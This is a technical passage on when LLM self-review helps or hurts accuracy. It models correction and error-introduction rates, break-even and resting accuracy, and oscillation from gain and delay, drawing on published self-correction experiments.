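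Prompting and training both made restarts more common but not more effective. Telling the model to stop and get back on track whenever it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. About half of the restarts improved the answer, with or without the instruction. Training the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts without raising their success rate.

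## When self-review removes more errors than it adds

The steered models' restarts show that more frequent review doesn't guarantee better work. The net effect of review depends on what share of wrong answers it corrects, what share of right answers it spoils, and how many answers were right to begin with.

### Two rates and a break-even point

Suppose a model answers a set of questions and revises each answer once, and someone with the answer key marks both versions. Each question has one of four outcomes.

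| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | Kept | Spoiled |
| Wrong at first | Corrected | Still wrong |

The correction rate, *c*, is the share of initially wrong answers that the revision makes right. The error-introduction rate, γ (gamma), is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. Write *p* for the accuracy of the first answers, as a fraction of all the questions. After the revision, *p*(1 − γ) of the answers are right because the model kept them, and (1 − *p*)*c* are right because it corrected them. The new accuracy is therefore

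*p*′ = *p*(1 − γ) + (1 − *p*)*c*

The revision helps if the corrected answers, (1 − *p*)*c*, outnumber the spoiled ones, *p*γ. Dividing both by γ(1 − *p*) gives the break-even condition:

*c* / γ > *p* / (1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is the odds that a first answer is right, which are 3 to 1 at 75% accuracy and 19 to 1 at 95%. A more accurate model has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct, so it needs a much better reviewer to gain anything.

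A reviewer with *c* = 0.30 and γ = 0.05 can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how many first answers are right. If 300 of 400 are right, the revision corrects 30 of the 100 wrong answers and spoils 15 of the right ones, so accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.7875. If 380 are right, it corrects 6 of the 20 wrong answers and spoils 19 of the right ones, so accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.9175, even though *c* is six times γ. At 95% initial accuracy, even a reviewer that corrected every error would lower accuracy if it spoiled more than one right answer in 19.

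A model that ignores its first answers and answers again from scratch, like the one in the example about Tao and colleagues' results, is exactly at break-even. If its chance of getting a particular question right is *q*, it goes from wrong to right with probability (1 − *q*)*q* and from right to wrong with probability *q*(1 − *q*). These probabilities are equal for every question, so *c*/γ equals *p*/(1 − *p*) however much the questions differ in difficulty. Only a ratio higher than this can be evidence that a model detects its errors.

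### Where repeated review settles

Many agents review their work more than once. If *c* and γ stay the same in every round, the formula for the new accuracy can be rearranged as

*p*′ = *c* + (1 − *c* − γ)*p*

Accuracy stops changing when corrections and spoiled answers balance, which happens at the resting accuracy *p*\* = *c*/(*c* + γ). Subtracting *p*\* from both sides gives

*p*′ − *p*\* = (1 − *c* − γ)(*p* − *p*\*)

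Each round therefore multiplies the distance from the resting accuracy by the convergence factor, 1 − *c* − γ. In the example, the resting accuracy is 0.30/0.35, or about 85.7%, and the convergence factor is 0.65, so each round removes 35% of the remaining distance.

| Round of review | Starting at 75% | Starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 78.8% | 91.8% |
| 2 | 81.2% | 89.6% |
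| 3 | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 84.5% | 86.8% |
| Many | 85.7% | 85.7% |

The resting accuracy is also the break-even point. Review helps a model that starts below it and harms one that starts above it, and after enough rounds the starting accuracy no longer matters. (If *c* + γ exceeds 1, the convergence factor is negative and accuracy alternates between the two sides of the resting point.)

The heater with a gain of 19 settled a little below the temperature on the dial. Repeated self-review likewise settles below its reference value, an error-free set of answers, whenever γ is above zero. The size of the gap depends only on the ratio of *c* to γ, so doubling *c* to 0.60 or halving γ to 0.025 would raise the resting accuracy in the example to the same 92.3%. If γ were zero, any positive *c* would eventually bring accuracy to 100%.

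Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this curve using different symbols. Their "confidence level", *CL*, is the probability that a right answer stays right, which is 1 − γ. Their "critique score", *CS*, is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right, which is *c*. They give the accuracy after *t* rounds as

*Acc*ₜ = *Upp* − αᵗ(*Upp* − *Acc*₀), where *Upp* = *CS*/(1 − *CL* + *CS*) and α = *CL* − *CS*

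Substituting 1 − γ for *CL* and *c* for *CS* turns *Upp* into *c*/(*c* + γ) and α into 1 − *c* − γ, so the two curves are identical. *Upp* stands for "upper bound", but it is an upper bound only when the first answers are less accurate than the resting point. When they are more accurate, it is a lower bound, and accuracy falls towards it.

Yang and colleagues estimated both rates from a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. They tested eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on eight datasets, though not in every combination. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. In another test, they supplied the first answers themselves, so that Llama 3 8B started at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% accuracy. It ended at the same accuracy each time, as the formula predicts.

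Their theory also explains why some prompts make self-review harmful. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, the question "Are you sure?" made Llama 3 8B abandon right answers. This raised γ and lowered the resting accuracy below the model's starting accuracy, so each round made the results worse. When the researchers froze every right answer as soon as the model produced it, which set γ to zero, accuracy climbed towards 100%.

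Yang and colleagues write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", which is revision without outside information. But their mathematics shows only that self-review has a limit, which can be high if γ is low enough. They measured low limits in particular models, most of them small, using a prompt that simply asked the question again.

### What a score before and after review can hide

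The best-known evidence against self-review comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked GPT-4 to solve 200 GSM8K problems, review its answers for mistakes and then answer again. It got 191 right at first, 183 after one round of review and 178 after two. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 62% to 43.5% and then to 36.5%. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The researchers suggest that the wrong options often looked relevant and that asking for a review made the model more likely to choose another one.

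GPT-4's net loss of eight correct answers is the number of right answers it made wrong minus the number of wrong answers it corrected. Because only nine answers were wrong at first, *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) calculates that GPT-4 corrected between zero and nine answers and made between 8 and 17 wrong. Its error-introduction rate was therefore between 4% and 9%, but its correction rate could have been anything from zero to 100%.

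If the rates stayed constant, the score after the second round narrows this down. Accuracy fell by 4 points and then by 2.5, so the convergence factor would be 2.5/4, or 0.625. The only rates that fit are *c* ≈ 0.32 and γ ≈ 0.06, close to those in the worked example. GPT-4 would have corrected about three answers and spoiled about 11 in the first round, and its accuracy would eventually settle at about 85%. The same calculation fails for GPT-4 Turbo, which went from 91.5% to 88% and then to 90%, because *c* and γ would have to add up to about 1.6. However, the rebound is only four questions and may be chance.

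Huang and colleagues also used the answer key to stop GPT-4 from revising answers that were already right. Its score then rose from 191 to 195. Reitich notes that GPT-4 must have corrected four of its nine wrong answers, since it could not spoil any right ones. Without the key, it introduced more errors than it corrected.

A low starting score can make self-review look better than it is. In a writing task from the Self-Refine experiments, the feedback prompt contained instructions that were missing from the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues reran the task, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. Exceeding the break-even ratio is therefore evidence of error detection only if the instructions for the first attempt were as good as those in the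 feedback prompt.

Reitich avoided the ambiguity in Huang's totals by recording each answer before and after a change. The experiment used a helper model instead of self-review, but the same way of counting applies. Llama 3.2 answered 500 arithmetic problems alone, then answered them again after being shown a worked solution from another model, Mistral. The models swapped roles in a second run.

| Model answering | Source of the worked solution | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
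|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 83.8% | 67.4% |
| Mistral | Llama 3.2 | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 34.6% | 85.2% |

With Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected about 40% of its errors, a higher rate than in the worked example, yet its accuracy fell by more than 16 points. Different starting accuracies explain part of the contrast between the rows, but the rates also differ because the better model's solutions were more worth copying. If Llama 3.2 had started at 83.8% with the rates in Mistral's row, its accuracy would have risen to about 92%.

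Extra material in the request can also lead a model to damage work that needs no change. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 short Python programs it had written that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them, and 100 when the request also included material from Mistral. Because every program worked at the start, the experiment measures only γ, which rose from 7.8% to 28.0%. The same material might have helped the model fix programs that failed.

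### How low the error-introduction rate has to be

In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng (2026) derive the same break-even condition from control theory, treating one model as both controller and plant. They tested seven models on GSM8K, harder mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark, and StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated steps of reasoning. A γ of about 0.5% separated the models that benefited from those that did not. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. The remaining models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy.

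A "verify-first" prompt reduced GPT-4o-mini's error-introduction rate, γ, from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. Models already below the boundary hardly changed. Because the prompt changed γ within the same model, this is stronger evidence than a comparison between models, which differ in many other ways.

At a γ of 2%, one round of review turns at most two in every hundred answers from right to wrong, so the 6.2-point loss presumably accumulated over repeated rounds. If γ stays at 2% and no errors are corrected, even a model that starts with every answer right takes slightly more than three rounds to lose that much.

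GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing once the damage was removed, because its correction rate was still low. Liu and Meng conclude that prompts can prevent harm, but real improvement requires a higher *c*, which probably has to come from training. The result for Llama 3.2's programs fits the first part of this conclusion, since changing the input to a revision changed γ substantially with the same model.

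The 0.5% boundary is not a general law, because the break-even value of γ, the share of correct answers that self-review makes wrong, depends on the model. It equals *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the model's accuracy before review and *c* is the share of its errors that it corrects. For a model with 95% accuracy that corrects a tenth of its errors, the break-even value is 0.53%, close to the boundary. For a model with the same correction rate and 50% accuracy, it is 10%.

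Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) confirm this with data in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They asked five models to revise their own answers and published the share of questions with each of the four outcomes. The table below shows rates calculated from some of their results. The logic task was to find true or false values that satisfy a formula. The two reasoning tasks come from the BBEH benchmark, and the expert questions come from Humanity's Last Exam.

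| Task | Model | First accuracy | *c* | γ | Highest γ without a loss | Revised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 24% | 93.6% |
| Open-ended reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 82.3% |
| Open-ended reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.2% | 24% | 25% | 39% | 43.4% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 85.1% |
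| Multiple-choice reasoning | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 36% | 34.5% |
| Expert questions | DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 100% | 20.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed a quarter of its right answers on open-ended reasoning to wrong ones but still gained five points, because it had so many wrong answers to correct. In the extreme case, DeepSeek V3.1 corrected more answers on the expert questions than it had originally gotten right, so its score would have risen even if it had changed every right answer to a wrong one. This gain may have little to do with noticing errors, since a model that scores 13.5% on multiple-choice questions might improve just by guessing again.

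The logic formulas gave the largest gains and the least damage. Solving such a formula is hard, but the model can easily check a solution by substituting the values. Stav and colleagues suggest that this explains the low γ. Within the BBEH benchmark, models also gained more on question types whose answers were easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.65. Other language models rated how verifiable each type was, so this figure is only indicative.

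As models improve, the break-even ratio rises and *c* may fall, because the remaining errors are harder to repair. Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. In Li's comparison, the more accurate model corrected 16.7% of its errors and the less accurate one 26.8%. A strong model therefore needs a very low γ to gain from reviewing its own work.

*AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of rebus puzzles, tests more recent models. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong first answers and changed 6 of 101 right ones to wrong, a net gain of 8.4 points in accuracy. At those rates, corrections and new errors would balance at an accuracy of about 79%, so the same reviewer would lower a starting accuracy of 90% to about 87%. Qwen 3.7 Plus corrected 20 of 203 wrong answers and changed 4 right ones to wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected only 3 of 99 wrong answers and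 changed as many right ones to wrong, excluding one correction between two nearly identical phrases.

These counts leave out puzzles without a complete pair of answers. GPT-5.6 Sol had only 44 pairs. For another model, Doubao, 84 of 216 pairs were incomplete, and 40 of those had a correct first answer. If the missing answers differ from the rest, the measured rates may be wrong.

Grading can also distort these rates. If a grading program cannot find the final answer in a model's first response but finds it in the second, it records a correction even if the reasoning did not change. If it finds the answer only in the first response, it records a spoiled answer. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) attributes most of the apparent effect of self-correction in models of up to 12 billion parameters to such differences in format, and provisionally finds the same in one much larger model.

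Large gains from self-review in small models need careful checking. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied 29 openly available models and found that revision raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 25.5 points while turning 19.1% of its correct answers into wrong ones. These figures imply that at most 63% of the first answers were marked correct, even if the model fixed every error. Some of the gain could come from first answers that were correct but in a format the grader did not recognise.

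### Whether the rates stay constant

The resting accuracy predicts accuracy after many rounds, so it depends on *c* and γ staying constant. It also assumes that the next revision depends only on whether the current answer is right, not on how the model arrived at it. Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates for Llama 3 8B. Their procedure helped keep the rates constant because the model saw only its latest answer. An agent in a loop like Self-Refine sees all its previous drafts and criticisms.

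Rates can change even without such a record. Suppose that half of a model's 100 wrong answers each have a 60% chance of being corrected in each round and the other half have no chance. The first round corrects 30 answers, so *c* is 0.30. The second corrects 12 of the remaining 70, or 17%, and the third corrects about 5 of the remaining 58, or 8%. The rate falls because a smaller share of the remaining errors can be corrected, even though the model's ability hasn't changed. A forecast based on the first round alone would overestimate how many errors later rounds correct.

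Reitich measured how much the mixture of questions matters. The arithmetic problems had five levels of complexity, based on how many operations they nested. When Mistral received Llama 3.2's solutions, a single pair of rates predicted its accuracy on new problems with an average error of 0.8 points when the mixture of levels stayed the same. The average error rose to 7.1 points when each test contained only one level. Using separate rates for each level reduced that error to 3.8 points.

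The way an agent presents its options can also change the rates. In another of Reitich's experiments, a judge model chose among four candidate answers to each of 200 GSM8K problems. With the original answer listed first, *c* was about 0.26 and γ about 0.02. Shuffling the candidates raised *c* to 0.35 and γ to 0.08, because the judge tended to pick whichever answer came first. The two rates therefore depend on the prompt, the inputs and the questions as well as the model, and developers have to measure them again when any of these changes.

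Reitich tested whether an answer's history matters by chaining two operations. Mistral first answered alone, then answered again after seeing Llama 3.2's solution. A third model, Qwen 2.5, checked the result and replaced any answer it judged wrong. If only the current answer's correctness matters, Qwen 2.5 should be equally likely to keep a right answer whether Mistral had it from the start or got it from Llama 3.2. Multiplying the probabilities for the two steps should then give the probabilities for the whole chain.

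This worked fairly well on average. Within each of three sets of 600 problems, the mean gap between the multiplied and the directly measured probabilities was between 0.02 and 0.06, though in one group of problems a probability was off by 0.13. Predictions for new problems were less reliable. When rates from two of the sets were pooled across problem types and used to predict final accuracy on the third, the predictions were off by 12 points for one type and 11 for another. Using separate rates for each type reduced these errors to about 2 and 6 points. The test involved two different operations performed by different models, so it is only indirect evidence about one model reviewing itself ten times.

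Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, studied repeated self-review in eight models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. In their method, the model writes its reasoning one step at a time and then judges whether the result is correct. If it approves the answer, the loop ends. Otherwise it looks for the first faulty step and resumes its reasoning from just before that step.

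The models' overall accuracy in judging answers stayed between 70% and 87% across rounds, but they became steadily more likely to flag wrong answers and much less likely to recognise right ones. In the later rounds, a right answer still in the loop had a high chance of another, unnecessary revision.

This could happen even if the models' judgement stayed the same, because answers leave the loop once the model approves them. Suppose a model always approves 80 of 100 right answers and always rejects the other 20. It recognises 80% of the right answers in the first round. If the 20 rejected answers are still right after revision, it recognises none of the right answers in the second round, although its judgement hasn't changed. Samanta and colleagues' measurements can't distinguish this selection effect from a real decline. In either case, a right answer that has been rejected several times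 is more likely to be rejected again.

Their figures also show that models often recovered right answers they had wrongly rejected. Over all the rounds, the models flagged about a quarter of the right answers they judged, but the whole process spoiled only 3.9% of the answers that were right at first. It corrected 10.8% of those that were wrong at first. If these rates are taken as γ and *c* for the whole process, the break-even point is a first accuracy of about 73%. Samanta and colleagues are right that the method fixes a larger share of errors than it introduces, but a model that starts above 73% would lose accuracy overall at the same rates.

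If the rates change during a run, accuracy can also rise for several rounds and then fall. The constant-rate formula rules this out when the convergence factor is between zero and one, because accuracy can then only move towards its resting point. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, criticise Yang and colleagues' theory for being unable to produce this curve. They describe loops in which accuracy peaks and then declines while the share of answers that pass the loop's own check keeps rising. However, their equation for accuracy has the same form as Yang and colleagues', so it can produce such a peak only if the rates change during the run.

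They treat the rates as stable only over a few rounds, and in some of their experiments a single repair had a 94% chance of damaging a valid answer. Measuring one round therefore gives good evidence of whether that review helped on those questions, but weak evidence of how the agent would perform after ten rounds.

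## Oscillation and overshoot

A feedback loop can fail even when its sensor is accurate, because a correction may be too large or may respond to a state that has already changed. Suppose an agent must bring a report to a fixed length, and its draft is 64 words too long. In each round, a program counts the words and the agent changes the length by *k* times the discrepancy, where *k* is the gain. With a gain of 0.5, the agent cuts 32 words in the first round, leaving the draft 32 words too long. With a gain of 1.5, it cuts 96 words and overshoots, leaving the draft 32 words too short.

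### How gain and delay make a loop swing

Write *e*ₜ for the discrepancy after *t* rounds. Each correction removes *k* × *e*ₜ, so

*e*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *k*) × *e*ₜ

With a gain between 0 and 1, the discrepancy shrinks steadily, and at exactly 1 the first correction removes all of it. Between 1 and 2, the factor 1 − *k* is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so the draft alternates between too short and too long, missing by less each time. Above 2, every swing is larger than the one before.

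Here, the gain *k* is the share of the discrepancy that one round removes. Cuts to a draft are permanent, so the corrections add up. This gain is not comparable with the heater's gain of 19, because a room leaks heat and the heater has to keep producing a large output for a small discrepancy.

Now suppose the word count reaches the agent one round late, so that it always describes the previous draft. The correction then depends on the older discrepancy:

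*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ − *k* × *e*ₜ₋₁

With a gain of 1, the agent first cuts 64 words and gets the length exactly right. It then receives the count for the original draft and cuts another 64. In the next round it makes no change, because the count it receives is for the draft that was the right length. Only then does it learn that the draft is too short, and it adds 64 words twice. The length never settles, although the same gain worked perfectly without a delay.

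We can find where the behaviour changes by assuming that each round multiplies the discrepancy by the same number, *z*. Substituting this into the equation gives *z*² − *z* + *k* = 0, so *z* = (1 ± √(1 − 4*k*))/2. Up to a gain *k* of 1/4, both solutions are positive real numbers below 1, and the discrepancy shrinks without changing sign. Above 1/4, the solutions are complex, so the discrepancy swings between positive and negative. The solutions then have magnitude √*k*, so the swings die out if *k* is below 1, persist if it equals 1 and grow if it is above 1.

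| Delay | Gain | Words too long, from the start to round 6 (negative means too short) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | Shrinks steadily |
| None | 1.5 | 64, −32, 16, −8, 4, −2, 1 | Alternates and shrinks |
| None | 2.5 | 64, −96, 144, −216, 324, −486, 729 | Alternates and grows |
| One round | 0.25 | 64, 48, 32, 20, 12, 7, 4 | Shrinks steadily |
| One round | 0.5 | 64, 32, 0, −16, −16, −8, 0 | Swings and shrinks |
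| One round | 1 | 64, 0, −64, −64, 0, 64, 64 | Swings without end |
| One round | 2 | 64, −64, −192, −64, 320, 448, −192 | Swings and grows |

Longer delays require smaller corrections. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) derives the limit for a delay of δ rounds in a model of several agents that correct one another. A loop like the one above settles only if its gain is below 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)).

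| Delay in rounds | Highest gain without swings | Gain at which swings stop dying out | Length of one full swing at that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 rounds |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 rounds |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 10 rounds |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 22 rounds |

Itkin also put LLM agents into such a loop. Three agents repeatedly estimated a number. The harness used the right value to calculate a correction with a gain of 0.5, then instructed the agents to follow it. When the correction used the current error, at most 4% of runs went clearly to both sides of the right value. When it used the error from five rounds earlier, 58% to 100% did, depending on which of six models the agents ran on. The theory predicts this, since 0.5 is well above the limit of 0.28. With this gain and delay, the agent in the report example would cut 32 words six times before the first cut affected its feedback, and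 the draft would go from 64 words too long to 128 too short.

The experiment shows that LLM agents can pass on a delayed correction, but because the harness imposed the correction rule, the result doesn't show that ordinary review follows such a rule. In a separate study with 400 factual questions, a verifier commented either on the current answers or on answers from five rounds earlier. The study could not establish whether the delay made errors more variable, largely because the agents often declined to answer.

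Factual errors also differ from word counts in that correcting them cannot overshoot to an opposite error, whereas a draft that is too long can be cut until it is too short. Itkin proves that an error that cannot fall below zero will shrink towards zero under a simple correction rule, whatever the delay, as long as nothing keeps adding new errors. If new errors keep arriving, the total can still rise and fall.

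### Steady accuracy and unsteady answers

When a model reviews many answers, its average accuracy behaves like the word count in the loop without a delay. The gain is the sum of the correction rate *c* and the error-introduction rate γ, and if it exceeds 1, accuracy alternates above and below its resting value. With *c* = 0.9 and γ = 0.6, accuracy goes from 0.80 to 0.50, then to 0.65 and 0.575, approaching the resting value of 0.60.

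Neither rate can exceed 1, so their sum, the gain, cannot exceed 2 and these swings can never grow. They are also probably rare. The largest gain in Stav and colleagues' results was about 0.8, for DeepSeek V3.1 on expert questions. The earlier estimate of 1.6 for GPT-4 Turbo depended on a rebound that may have been due to chance.

Individual answers can keep changing after the average has settled. At the resting accuracy, *c*/(*c* + γ), the share of all answers that goes from right to wrong in a round is

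γ × *c*/(*c* + γ) = *c*γ/(*c* + γ)

The same share goes from wrong to right, so the total flip rate is 2*c*γ/(*c* + γ). With *c* = 0.30 and γ = 0.05, it is 8.6%. In a set of 400 questions, about 17 answers become right and 17 become wrong in every round, while accuracy stays at 85.7%. With *c* = 0.9 and γ = 0.6, the flip rate is 72%. Whether a person who asked one of those questions gets a right answer depends on the round in which the agent stops.

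### Four causes of alternating output

Delay, excessive correction, conflicting standards and random sampling can each make an agent go from one version to another and back, so an observer cannot conclude from this pattern alone that the agent's gain is too high. Each cause calls for a different repair, and an experimenter can separate them by changing one thing at a time.

| Cause | Example | Test |
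|---|---|---|
| Delay | The agent cuts words in response to an old count | Supply current feedback: the swings shrink, and each takes fewer rounds |
| Excessive correction | The agent rewrites a whole section to repair one sentence | Keep the feedback current and limit the size of each edit: the swings die out |
| Two standards | One reviewer wants 800 words and another wants 1,000 | Apply only one standard: the alternation ends |
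| Random sampling | The model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% | Repeat one step many times from the same context: the answers vary as much as they did between rounds |

Smaller edits reduce a conflict between standards without resolving it. If the two reviewers take turns and the agent removes the whole discrepancy each time, the report alternates between 800 and 1,000 words. If the agent removes only half the discrepancy (a gain of 0.5), the report eventually alternates between about 867 and 933 words. An agent that rewrites its own instructions complicates this further, because the standard also changes.

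Random sampling can look like oscillation. Suppose a model ignores its history and gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. Three answers in a row have a 21% chance of forming the pattern A-B-A or B-A-B. Over a first answer and three revisions, the chance that the pattern appears at least once is 33%. Shuffling the order of the answers within each run helps distinguish sampling from real alternation. If the model is only sampling, the pattern will be as common after shuffling as before, whereas real alternation makes it more common in the original order.

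*Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) found that self-review made ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek models waver in both their intermediate and final answers, and caused "prompt bias" on simple factual questions. Repeating the question alleviated these failures, as did fine-tuning on a few examples. That repetition helped suggests the models face conflicting standards, since the original question calls for the true answer while the request for a review implies that the current answer is wrong. Restating the goal would address that conflict more directly than reducing the gain.

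Alternation can also come from the task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The models soon alternated between two groups of similar wordings. Neither randomly choosing among four prompts nor switching among four models broke the cycle. Paraphrasing requires changing the wording while keeping the meaning. If a model strongly prefers a few wordings, it can return to one it has already used.

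The researchers score this pattern as one minus the average edit distance between each version and the version two rounds earlier, measured as a share of the text's length. GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. A text that had stopped changing would score 1, so the score indicates a cycle only when neighbouring versions differ more than versions two rounds apart. The researchers' comparisons of all 15 versions show this alternation.

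### What CyberCorrect measured

*CyberCorrect*, the system of Wu and colleagues that treats the model as the plant, includes rules against both overshoot and oscillation. After each revision, the system recalculates its 0-to-1 severity score and applies these rules in order:

1. If severity has changed by less than 0.05, the loop ends and returns the new answer.
2. If the answer matches the one from two rounds earlier but not the one in between, the loop ends and returns the stored version with the lowest severity.
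3. If severity has risen by more than 0.1, the system discards the revision and goes back to the previous version.
4. After three revisions, the loop ends in any case.

The first rule detects only a lack of progress, so it treats an answer whose severity goes from 0.64 to 0.62 as converged, even though the system's threshold for an error is 0.3. Rollback can also fail because it depends on the detector. If the model replaces a hesitant right answer with a confident wrong one, severity falls and the system keeps the wrong answer.

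Wu and colleagues compared the system with four other ways of revising answers, using GPT-4 on 440 reasoning tasks. Chain-of-Verification, the strongest alternative, breaks a claim into smaller questions the model can check. The overshoot rate is the share of tasks in which severity ever rose by more than 0.1, and the oscillation rate is the share in which the answer followed the A-B-A pattern. The last column, calculated from their other results, estimates how many tasks went from a right answer to a wrong one.

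| Method | Final accuracy | Overshoot rate | Oscillation rate | Right answers spoiled, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request to reconsider | 61.2% | 22.7% | 14.5% | 10.7% |
| Self-Refine | 70.3% | 18.3% | 11.2% | 9.6% |
| Reflexion | 71.9% | 16.1% | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 73.6% | 13.9% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| CyberCorrect | 79.8% | 8.2% | 3.6% | 7.2% |

Without revision, GPT-4 got 58.4% of the tasks right and 41.6% wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 58.3% of the wrong answers, or about 24.3% of all tasks, but accuracy rose by only 15.2 points. If every method started with the same first answers, Chain-of-Verification must also have changed right answers to wrong ones on about 9.1% of all tasks. By the same estimate, CyberCorrect did this about 21% less often. Wu and colleagues report a 41% reduction in overshoot, but they measured it with the same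 detector that controls the system's rollbacks.

Their experiments with parts removed raise another doubt about the overshoot rate. Without rollback, the rate rose from 8.2% to 15.6%, while accuracy fell by only 2.7 points. But the system can undo an overshoot only after it has happened, so rollback should not affect whether a task has ever had one. The count may therefore leave out revisions that the system undid. The error detector contributed more to accuracy, which fell by 7.4 points without it.

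Chance alone could produce an oscillation rate close to CyberCorrect's 3.6%. If 10% of the tasks had the 70–30 uncertainty described above, random sampling would give a rate of about 3.3%. The system also stopped after 2.1 rounds on average. An A-B-A pattern needs at least two revisions, so stopping early lowers the rate even if the corrections are no better. A run limited to three revisions is also too short to show the six-round swings that a one-round delay can cause.

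The benchmark favours a system built to find separate, identifiable mistakes. GPT-4 wrote the tasks, and 360 of the 440 contain one planted error of a type that the controller has a prompt for. On 500 problems from the public MATH benchmark, the gain over Chain-of-Verification was smaller, at 3.2 points, and the overshoot rate fell from 11.8% to 7.3%. A test with Claude 3.5 gave similar results. Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones may need different thresholds or gain less from the rules.

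### Texts that settle and errors that stay

Repeated self-revision often settles down. In *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) reported that performance converged over several rounds of question answering. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the text itself changed when GPT-5.5, with explicit reasoning switched off, revised 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times each. At a temperature of 0, the setting that makes output least random, the first revision changed about 5.9% of the text and the last changed 0.03%. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average.

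At the default temperature, the average size of the edits closely followed the curve

Δₜ ≈ 0.0585*e*^(−0.923*t*) + 0.007

where Δₜ is the share of the text that changes in round *t* and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Apart from the small constant at the end, each edit is about 40% as large as the one before. The researchers call this textual relaxation and found no sign of persistent oscillation. An undelayed loop with a gain of 0.6 would show the same decline. So would one with a gain of 1.4, because edit distance does not record the direction of a change.

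In the final round, 92% of the abstracts stayed exactly the same at a temperature of 0, compared with 56% at the default. The remaining edits at the default setting were small, changing 0.55% of the text on average, so most of these late edits appear to be sampling noise.

The prompt told GPT-5.5 to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary synonyms, whereas the models in the paraphrasing experiment had to produce a new wording every time. This difference suggests that the instruction strongly affects whether the text stops changing over repeated revisions, although the models and texts also differed.

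A text settles when the model finds nothing more to change, so any error the model cannot detect remains. The prompt for the abstracts also required GPT-5.5 to preserve all numerical values. If an abstract had reported an accuracy of 92% when the experiment found 29%, a model that followed the prompt would have polished the sentence and kept the wrong number. Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the final version of each of the ten abstracts it judged, but it compared the versions only with one another, not with the underlying experiments.

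Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, observed this kind of persistent error in multiple-choice questions. Six models, from SmolLM2 1.7B to Gemini 2.0 Flash, reviewed their answers for up to five rounds. They mostly kept right choices but rarely corrected wrong ones. The researchers call this "logit inertia", meaning that the option that starts with the highest score tends to stay ahead. The same models changed their answers much more often when they answered the same questions in open-ended form. Early changes often helped, but later ones increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones.

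Multiple-choice answers are not always so stable, since GPT-3.5 lost accuracy in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Stability evidently depends on the prompt and the questions as well as the answer format.

Stability gives little information about accuracy because the two depend on different combinations of the same rates. A reviewer with *c* = 0.03 and γ = 0.005 has the same resting accuracy, 85.7%, as one with *c* = 0.6 and γ = 0.1. At that accuracy, the first changes the correctness of 0.9% of answers per round and the second changes 17%. The first reviewer would take much longer to improve a poor set of first answers.

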